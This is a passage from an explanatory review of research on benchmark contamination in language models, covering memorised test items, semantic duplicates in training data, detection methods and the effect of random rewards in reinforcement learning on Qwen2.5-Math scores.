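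That conclusion depends heavily on extrapolation. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it to at most five model sizes, with one training run each. Compute varied by a factor of about 100, a narrow range for estimating a limit at infinite compute. The finding that one copy measurably lowers the loss is much safer.

While marking the answers, they also found a bug in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. The program had been marking about 30% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong, so some MATH scores that other researchers obtained with it before late August 2025 may be too low.

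### Long solutions and random sampling

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. On MATH it has to write a solution, which can run to almost 2,000 tokens, and one wrong token can make it depart from a memorised text. The sampling temperature affects how often this happens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

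Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99%. At temperature 0 it reproduces the whole solution. At temperature 1 it reproduces the first 100 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the first 400 with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most ten copies of the test items, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

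A model also tends to become surer of a memorised text as it goes along, so its probabilities do not stay at 99%. They describe the loss on the t-th token as E + A × t^(−α), with E, A and α specific to each model. The probability of reciting T tokens is then approximately

P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1)).

Some invented values show the three kinds of behaviour that this formula allows:

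| Behaviour | E | A | α | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exponentially fast decoherence" | 0.02 | 0 | – | 14% | Practically 0% |
| "Brittle memorization" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.2% |
| "Deterministic lock-in" | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 41% | 38% |

In the last row, certainty grows faster than mistakes accumulate, so even a very long solution is likely to stay correct. Raising the temperature has much the same effect as lowering α and can move a model from the last row to the middle one.

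Sampling at high temperature has been called a "truth serum" on the grounds that it separates recitation from ability. But random sampling also lowers the scores of clean models, so a drop in score would suggest contamination only if it were much larger than the drop in a comparable model known to be clean.

### How contamination fades

Later pretraining can weaken a model's memory of a test item that appeared earlier in the training text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied this with questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They first removed questions that closely resembled each other, because all seven benchmarks contained near-duplicates or questions whose text gives away the answer to another. They then split the remaining questions into groups, added each group to the training text a different number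 of times, and left 10,000 questions out.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on the Chinchilla amount of text.

| Weights | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

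Four copies of the test items added 15 points for the two larger models. Training on more text reduced the effect. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

To see more directly how the advantage fades, the researchers trained the smallest model on one Chinchilla amount of clean text (2.5 billion tokens), inserted the questions during the next, and then continued with new clean text. After one further Chinchilla amount, every group of questions still had an advantage. After five, even the questions with 144 copies had none. When the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

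*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment with the same questions and finds the same fading, except that the group with 144 copies keeps a statistically significant advantage. It suggests that the questions in that group may have been easier than the others. If so, the comparison between groups in the original experiment may also have been slightly inaccurate.

A larger model behaved similarly. Bordt and colleagues trained an unfinished version of the first 7-billion-weight OLMo model on four copies of each of four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed training on the ordinary data. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

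Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, the fraction of an early update that remains after T steps is (1 − γλ)^T. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step keeps 99.997%, but only about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In their experiments the advantage faded faster than this. From the published settings of larger models, they estimate that OLMo with 7 billion weights had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 with 405 billion weights the first 10%. These estimates are rough because early data can still influence a model by steering its later training.

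These results differ from those on MATH, where a single copy had a detectable effect. To explain the difference, Schaeffer and colleagues draw on *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which proposes that the effect depends on the dose, meaning the share of the training text that comes from the test set. The same copies can therefore have a large effect in a small corpus and a negligible one in a large corpus. Their own experiments support this. They trained some models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of text, keeping the number of copies fixed and adding new web text. The loss on MATH fell for models with few copies but rose for models with many.

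The number of copies relative to the amount of training data explains much of their effect, but timing also matters. In the experiment with inserted questions, 144 copies over seven Chinchilla amounts, or about 21 per Chinchilla amount, appeared near the beginning of training and had no effect at the end. The run in which 12 copies added 18 points had only 6 per Chinchilla amount, but they were spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues also found that evenly spaced copies had the strongest effect, even compared with copies concentrated near the end.

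The effect of copies also depends on the kind of test. Four copies of each multiple-choice question made up only about 0.01% of the training text of the model with 774 million weights, but raised its score on those questions by 15 points. Ten copies of MATH made up 0.2% of the largest model's training text but hardly changed its MATH score.

Developers now train most models on far more data than the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies early in pretraining probably have little effect on scores. Copies in post-training data are more worrying, because little or no new text follows them. The effect of post-training on contamination from earlier stages is harder to predict. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training set, the loss on the test set fell for models trained on fewer than ten copies and rose for models trained on more, apparently because the latter lost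 some of what they had memorised. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, by contrast, reinforcement learning seems to have brought out memorised answers.

### Paraphrases in the OLMo3 corpus

A semantic duplicate is a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such items in the training data of OLMo3. They use a fairly broad definition, under which a training item also counts if it poses a harder problem whose solution contains the solution to the test item. Here is one of the pairs they found, from MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises:

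| | Test item | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" | A function described as taking a list that may contain other lists and returning all the elements |
| Method | Keeps a pile of lists still to be unpacked, then reverses the result | Calls itself on each inner list |
| Output for [1, [2, [3, 4]]] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |

The two programs share hardly any wording, so the researchers had to search by meaning:

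1. They took all of OLMo3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total.
2. An embedding model turned every passage and every test item into a vector. Passages with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are.
3. For each test item and each of five training data sets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages.
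4. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs it had accepted.
5. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Where the training item was a harder problem containing the test item, it missed 30% of pairs for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

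Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate by this method for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates.

The claim that every item has a duplicate is less certain for MBPP, because even a small error rate makes a false duplicate likely when an item has many candidates. The first judge accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs, in a sample of only 20. If its errors were independent, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%, chance of getting at least one false duplicate. The second check, by Gemini 3 Pro, should have removed many of these. Genuine duplicates must also be common, because about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates counted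 as duplicates, far more than a 5% error rate would produce. But whether every item has one depends on the accuracy of the second check.

The first judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs, so chance errors are less of a concern there. However, the instructions for the final check allowed a text to count if it gave important insight into a major part of the problem, even if it did not pose the same problem.

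It is also debatable whether all these duplicates should count as contamination. Anyone who learns to program will meet an exercise like flattening a list, and removing every equivalent of an MBPP problem from a corpus would take out much of an introductory programming course. But the duplicates do show that a high MBPP score is no evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

### What the filters miss

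Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several developers' decontamination methods on the pairs they had found. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's method for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4's rule (a shared string of 50 characters) | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3's rule (13 words in a row) | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| OLMo3's own method | 5.8 | 0.1 |
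| All these and three others together | 10.9 | 0.6 |

The comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because the OLMo team had already filtered the corpus and these pairs are what was left. Still, most of the methods detect shared strings, which two differently written programs seldom have.

They also found that OLMo3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. The OLMo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and has since corrected the error.

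OLMo3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers think copies of test items in the training data were the likely cause. That is plausible, but the score had already risen by 10 points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates. More surprisingly, the model still got two thirds of the test wrong after being trained on half of it. Reinforcement learning typically does not train a model to reproduce a given solution, so it may cause less memorisation than ordinary training on the same items.

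### Training on one half of a benchmark

Duplicates can be present in the training data without raising scores. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned OLMo3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from that half (seen), the items from the other half (unseen), and, as a control, a different benchmark from a related area. If the score rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation, because what the model learned carries over to new items from the same benchmark but no further.

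The MuSR items are 250 long murder mysteries with two suspects each, so guessing scores 50%. MuSR's creators generated each story from a diagram of the clues and what follows from them, so new stories could be written with the same logic. For ZebraLogic, the researchers reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, a language model rephrased the tasks and wrote new programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

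| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC Challenge | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
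| | Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Rephrased tasks, new programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Only the MuSR results clearly fit the description of shallow generalisation. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves while the control score stayed flat. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates did almost nothing or made the model worse. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in OLMo3's reinforcement-learning data. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by 12 points, more than they raised the score on either half, so the model seems to have become better at short Python exercises in general.

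The control benchmarks are weak, as the researchers acknowledge. OLMo3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. On a test this hard, a model's score may stay flat even if the model has improved at solving mysteries. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

The equal gains on the two halves of MuSR also leave open whether duplication matters at all. A model that improves as much on unseen items as on items it trained on has probably learned how to handle this kind of story, and training on other murder mysteries might have worked just as well. That would be training on the test task, which doesn't require duplicates of test items. The worked solutions may also have helped, since they came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model.

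Spiesberger and colleagues reply that fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts in the corpus brought almost no gain. But they found nothing like a MuSR mystery in the data they searched, so even the most similar texts gave the model little relevant practice. Fine-tuning on newly generated mysteries that match no test item would be a better comparison.

They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They then fine-tuned three base models either on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each seen MuSR item. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of the models trained with duplicates after ten passes through the data.

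| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 7 billion weights | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 15.3 | 11.4 |

All six differences are statistically significant. For OLMo3, though, there was no difference on the unseen half after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model without duplicates got worse.

The estimate of 10 to 11 points on unseen items should not be subtracted from any published score, because it combines the duplication rate of simple programming exercises with synthetic duplicates of murder mysteries, for which the search had found no natural duplicates. A rate of 4 in 10,000 is realistic for one item, but the 125 seen items together made murder mysteries 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that a modest amount of such material can raise scores on new items of the same kind, but how often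 this happens in practice is still unknown.

These results differ greatly from those on MATH, where models that had memorised the test set did no better on reworded problems. Those models were at least 20 times smaller than OLMo3 and could barely do mathematics, whereas OLMo3 could already solve many of the mysteries and was trained on worked reasoning. Memorising the text of an answer is different from learning from a solution, and a capable model can probably do both.

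### Quality filters and benchmark-like pages

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect and keep what a classifier rates as high quality. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, tested whether this step favours leaked test items. They hid 35 items from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers. The classifier used for OLMo2's data ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%.

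If a developer keeps only that top 5%, all the leaked items remain while 95% of the other text is removed, so the leaked items' share of the corpus rises twentyfold without anyone adding a copy. The classifier was trained to pick out instruction data and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, so it is not surprising that it favours short questions with clear answers. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built for their own models, which rates text for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour the test items.

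Thirty-five items is a very small sample, and each was a clean document containing only a question and its answer. A real leak may sit in the middle of a messy page that the classifier would rate lower. The researchers also found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The filter could have caused this increase, but the data sources had also changed, and some matches were only stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

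Every model they tested scored 4 to 9 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest. As with GPT-3 and PIQA, the models may have memorised the matched questions, or those questions may be easier. They did not remove test items from their own corpus, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not done so thoroughly either.

### Detection when the corpus is secret

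Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data have to infer contamination from its behaviour. CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, is one of the simpler methods. It measures how probable a model finds each item of a data set on its own, and again with another item from the same set placed in front. An example usually helps with unfamiliar data because it shows the style and format. If the model already knows the data set, the example adds little and may disturb what it has memorised. The score is the share of items that become less probable:

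S = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0],

where Δ(xᵢ) is the change in the average log-probability of item xᵢ, and 1[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC gave data sets used in training a higher score than unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons. A simpler method based on the model's loss did so in 75.7%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign, but note that unseen data can score as high as 60%.

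CoDeC detects a model's familiarity with a kind of data more than its exposure to particular items. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. This makes the method harder to evade by rewording test items, but the method cannot distinguish a model trained on the test set from one trained, as is normally allowed, on the benchmark's official training set.

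Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other methods on exactly this distinction, using 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. Each method had its own weakness:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect data with similar data that the model has certainly not seen. It did well on parts of the Pile, where the two sets were alike. But it wrongly reported that OLMo2 had trained on the training sets of MMLU and DROP, probably because those differ from the test sets in style or difficulty.
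- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** avoids the need for unseen data by having a small model write some. A benchmark is too small to train that model well, and a classifier could tell its text from the real thing. With far more data, the method's correct results on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.
- **CoDeC** gave nearly the same score to the training and test portions of the same data set.

The tests on OLMo2 show that such results can add little information. They covered the training and test sets of three benchmarks in three model sizes, 18 cases in all. The three methods were right in 12, 13 and 9 cases. Always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15, because OLMo2 had trained only on the GSM8K training set.

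CoDeC's developers did not design it to separate two halves of the same data set. Zarzecki and colleagues still consider it useful for comparing many models on one benchmark and picking out unusual ones. They conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace published training data.

A negative result needs particular care, because a test may find nothing simply because it is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

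m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))².

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e is the average difference in the detector's score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen half the benchmark, about 100 items are enough. If the model has seen a tenth, the auditor needs almost 2,500, which is more than many benchmarks contain. The formula is a rough guide, and in their own trials it was unreliable when the number of items it gave was small.

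Paraphrases are even harder to detect. When Shihab and colleagues added test items to the training data of a small Pythia model, exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's performance on original and reworded test items, since a model that has memorised the originals should do better on them. After adjustment for a clean model's results, the average gap was 0.19 for models trained on the test set and almost zero for models trained only on the official training set. For models trained on a paraphrased test set it was −0.09, so the audit would have classed them as clean.

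## Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 with random rewards

Developers often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025, researchers found that such training raised the mathematics score of one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models by more than 20 points even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to reach the higher score. Researchers disagree about whether it had already learned a useful way of working through problems, memorised the test problems, or both.

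### How checkable rewards change a model

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, calculated within the group of answers.
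4. The weights change so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training uses no worked solutions. Each step only makes text that the model generated more or less likely, so the result depends heavily on what the model tended to generate beforehand.

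If a coin toss decides the rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. The updates should cancel out on average, so the score should stay flat or drift.

### Gains from right, wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, under several reward rules. They tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training. Each final score in the table is 49.4% plus the reported gain.

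| What earns a reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| The right answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so rewarding them still encouraged mostly sound reasoning. The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. They were about the same whether the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, although the model improved at different speeds. With no rewards at all, the model did not change.

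Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved under all the non-random reward rules. Two versions of OLMo2 improved substantially only when right answers earned the reward, and Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Many researchers had been testing new reinforcement learning methods mainly on Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other model families and usually found no gain.

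### Python that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It had no means of running the code, so it also wrote what it predicted the output would be. It got 60.9% of these answers right, but only 28.0% of those in ordinary language. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but 28.0% is the figure that fits the overall score.)

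With random rewards, the share of answers containing Python gradually rose to 95.6%. If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 0.306 × (60.9 − 28.0), or 10 points, roughly half the gain.

The researchers also tested the habit directly by forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. Its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and OLMo2-7B's by 1.2. This is good evidence that code reasoning helps Qwen2.5-Math in particular.

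Python use does not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model improved as much on MATH-500 as before, though it gained less on harder tests. They mention that training may also have encouraged the model to repeat itself less.

The proposed explanation for how random rewards could strengthen a habit is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Above the band, GRPO ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. Below the band, it does the reverse. A token that starts at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, it can never rise above the band. GRPO therefore never ignores upward pushes on this token, but it does ignore downward pushes once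 the probability falls below 0.68. Random rewards should thus make the model's most probable choices more probable.

Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably raise the score in 650 steps. But those runs were very unstable, and the score still rose with some seeds. Clipping may therefore make the improvement more likely without being necessary for it.

### Finishing problems from their first words

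Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
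| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two tests are newer than the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems exactly, which is hard to explain unless their text was in its training data. Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern.

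Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This comparison is much less informative, because the Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly in the same format. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Its score fell from 43.6% on complete problems to 15.0% on truncated ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 72.2% to 53.6%, keeping about three quarters of its score.

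Wu and colleagues then tried random rewards on problems that could not have leaked. A program combined whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into sums of a chosen length. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such sums and tested it on 300 others, separately for sums of 5 and 10 steps. Exact answers were too rare to give the model much to learn from, so an answer a to a sum with the true value b earned partial credit:

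r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain, which faded as the sums got longer. Rewards that favoured bad answers quickly ruined performance.

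### What the two explanations share

Both groups think that clipping strengthens what is already probable under the model. Shao and colleagues think this is a way of solving problems, which should also help on new problems of the same kind, but Wu and colleagues think it is mainly memorised answers to MATH-500, which would not help on new problems.

The arithmetic experiment cannot fully settle this, because the sums are not only new but also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with awkward decimals, whereas MATH-500 contains algebra, geometry and other competition topics. Random rewards might fail on the sums because the model has no helpful tendency there to strengthen, even if it has one for competition problems. The result therefore does not rule out mathematical strength as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it does.

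Shao and colleagues' results include evidence for and against the memory explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, training with right answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This difference fits the memory explanation, although each contest has only 30 problems. However, Shao and colleagues also report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which reciting stored answers cannot explain.

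The two explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues found working Python code in some of the answers to truncated problems, and suspect that the corpus contained benchmark problems with detailed solutions. If some of those solutions were in Python, writing Python would also be the easiest way for the model to continue a remembered solution.

### The score before training

The gains in the first table are measured from a starting score of 49.4%, which may be much too low. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its official system prompt. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% with the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without the template, the same model scored 72.2% with no reinforcement learning.

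The model trained on random rewards finished at 70.8%, slightly below that. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment does not show that random or wrong rewards beat the untrained model at its best. Only the model trained on right answers and the one trained on its own most common answers finished clearly higher, at 78.5% and 76.5%.

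The template also lowers scores on new problems. On LiveMathBench, averaged over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.5% without it and 5.8% with it. The effect therefore does not depend on memorised problems, and a model could also improve its score on a clean test by adapting to the template. Shao and colleagues found the model so sensitive to prompts that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score considerably.

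Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found the same problem in most of them. These papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than Alibaba or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score in a better test. However, this comparison combines scores from different set-ups, some with worked examples in the prompt and some without. A better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, so a fair test would give each version of a model the prompt that suits it best.

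### Later experiments with random rewards

Other researchers have since questioned the roles of clipping and contamination, and whether the effect is reliable. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left scores flat with simpler algorithms such as RLOO and REBEL, but could raise or lower them considerably with GRPO and the related PPO. GRPO also favoured choices that were likely at the start in a toy problem without a language model. These results support the view that the algorithm is partly responsible for the effect, but not that random rewards reliably improve scores.

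Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. In their account, clipping mainly makes the model more certain of its answers, which does not by itself improve the answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, another Alibaba model, and so reject contamination as the full explanation. But their main test was again MATH-500, and some of their models had been trained on other models' output, which may have included similar problems.

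Chen and colleagues think the model's accuracy matters more. Random rewards do harm when they happen to encourage a wrong answer or discourage a right one, and a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. This explains why random rewards are less harmful to a strong model, but it explains less well why the model improves.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that unusual results, such as gains from random rewards, appear when the pretrained model is already good at the task, meaning that at least one of several attempts is usually right. Llama benefited from such rewards on only two kinds of task, and it used no code on them before or after training. Training can therefore strengthen other habits besides code reasoning.

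The best evidence that random rewards can raise scores without leaked problems comes from OLMo2. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model on newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage scored 2.5%. Rewarding right answers added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. A checkpoint trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture with more task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

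The eight runs behind that average differed greatly by chance. Four of them reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Shao and colleagues' finding that OLMo2 did not benefit on MATH-500 may therefore hold only for the checkpoint and task they used.

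Mao and colleagues also challenge the account based on accuracy. They trained the checkpoints from just before and just after the change of data on the same saved answers, with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on answers from the earlier checkpoint, compared with 0.6 for the earlier checkpoint, and 13.7 points on its own answers, compared with 2.9. Since both checkpoints were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, the difference must come from how they responded to training.

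In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A model cannot learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so the training must have made it better at using what it already knew. They accept that this improvement could be as shallow as choosing tokens more reliably. Leaked answers cannot explain the gain, because the problems were new, but earlier practice on the task could, because OLMo2 had already trained on the GSM8K training set.

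*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It finds more agreement that any reward can look useful when the test is older than the model.

Even the gain from correct rewards may come from a small change in behaviour. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of each solution, but the trained model had to supply the right tokens where the two differed.

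### How post-training revives a leak

Nobody outside Alibaba can compare Qwen2.5 with a version that was never trained on MATH-500. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, made a similar comparison with smaller models and other tests. They used two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, and continued pretraining two copies of each model on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, they inserted the GSM8K and MBPP test items five times within the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both copies on the benchmarks' official training sets, either by fine-tuning on worked answers or by GRPO.

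The leaked items raised scores at first, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated and clean models scored almost the same. After either kind of post-training, the contaminated models were usually more than 2 points ahead again, and in one case 4. Testing only the base model can therefore miss an effect of contamination that appears after post-training.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO they also had one, though smaller, on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. In larger models, the advantage after fine-tuning was more specific to GSM8K, while the advantage after GRPO carried over more to GSMPlus. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning can turn leaked items into a more general skill.

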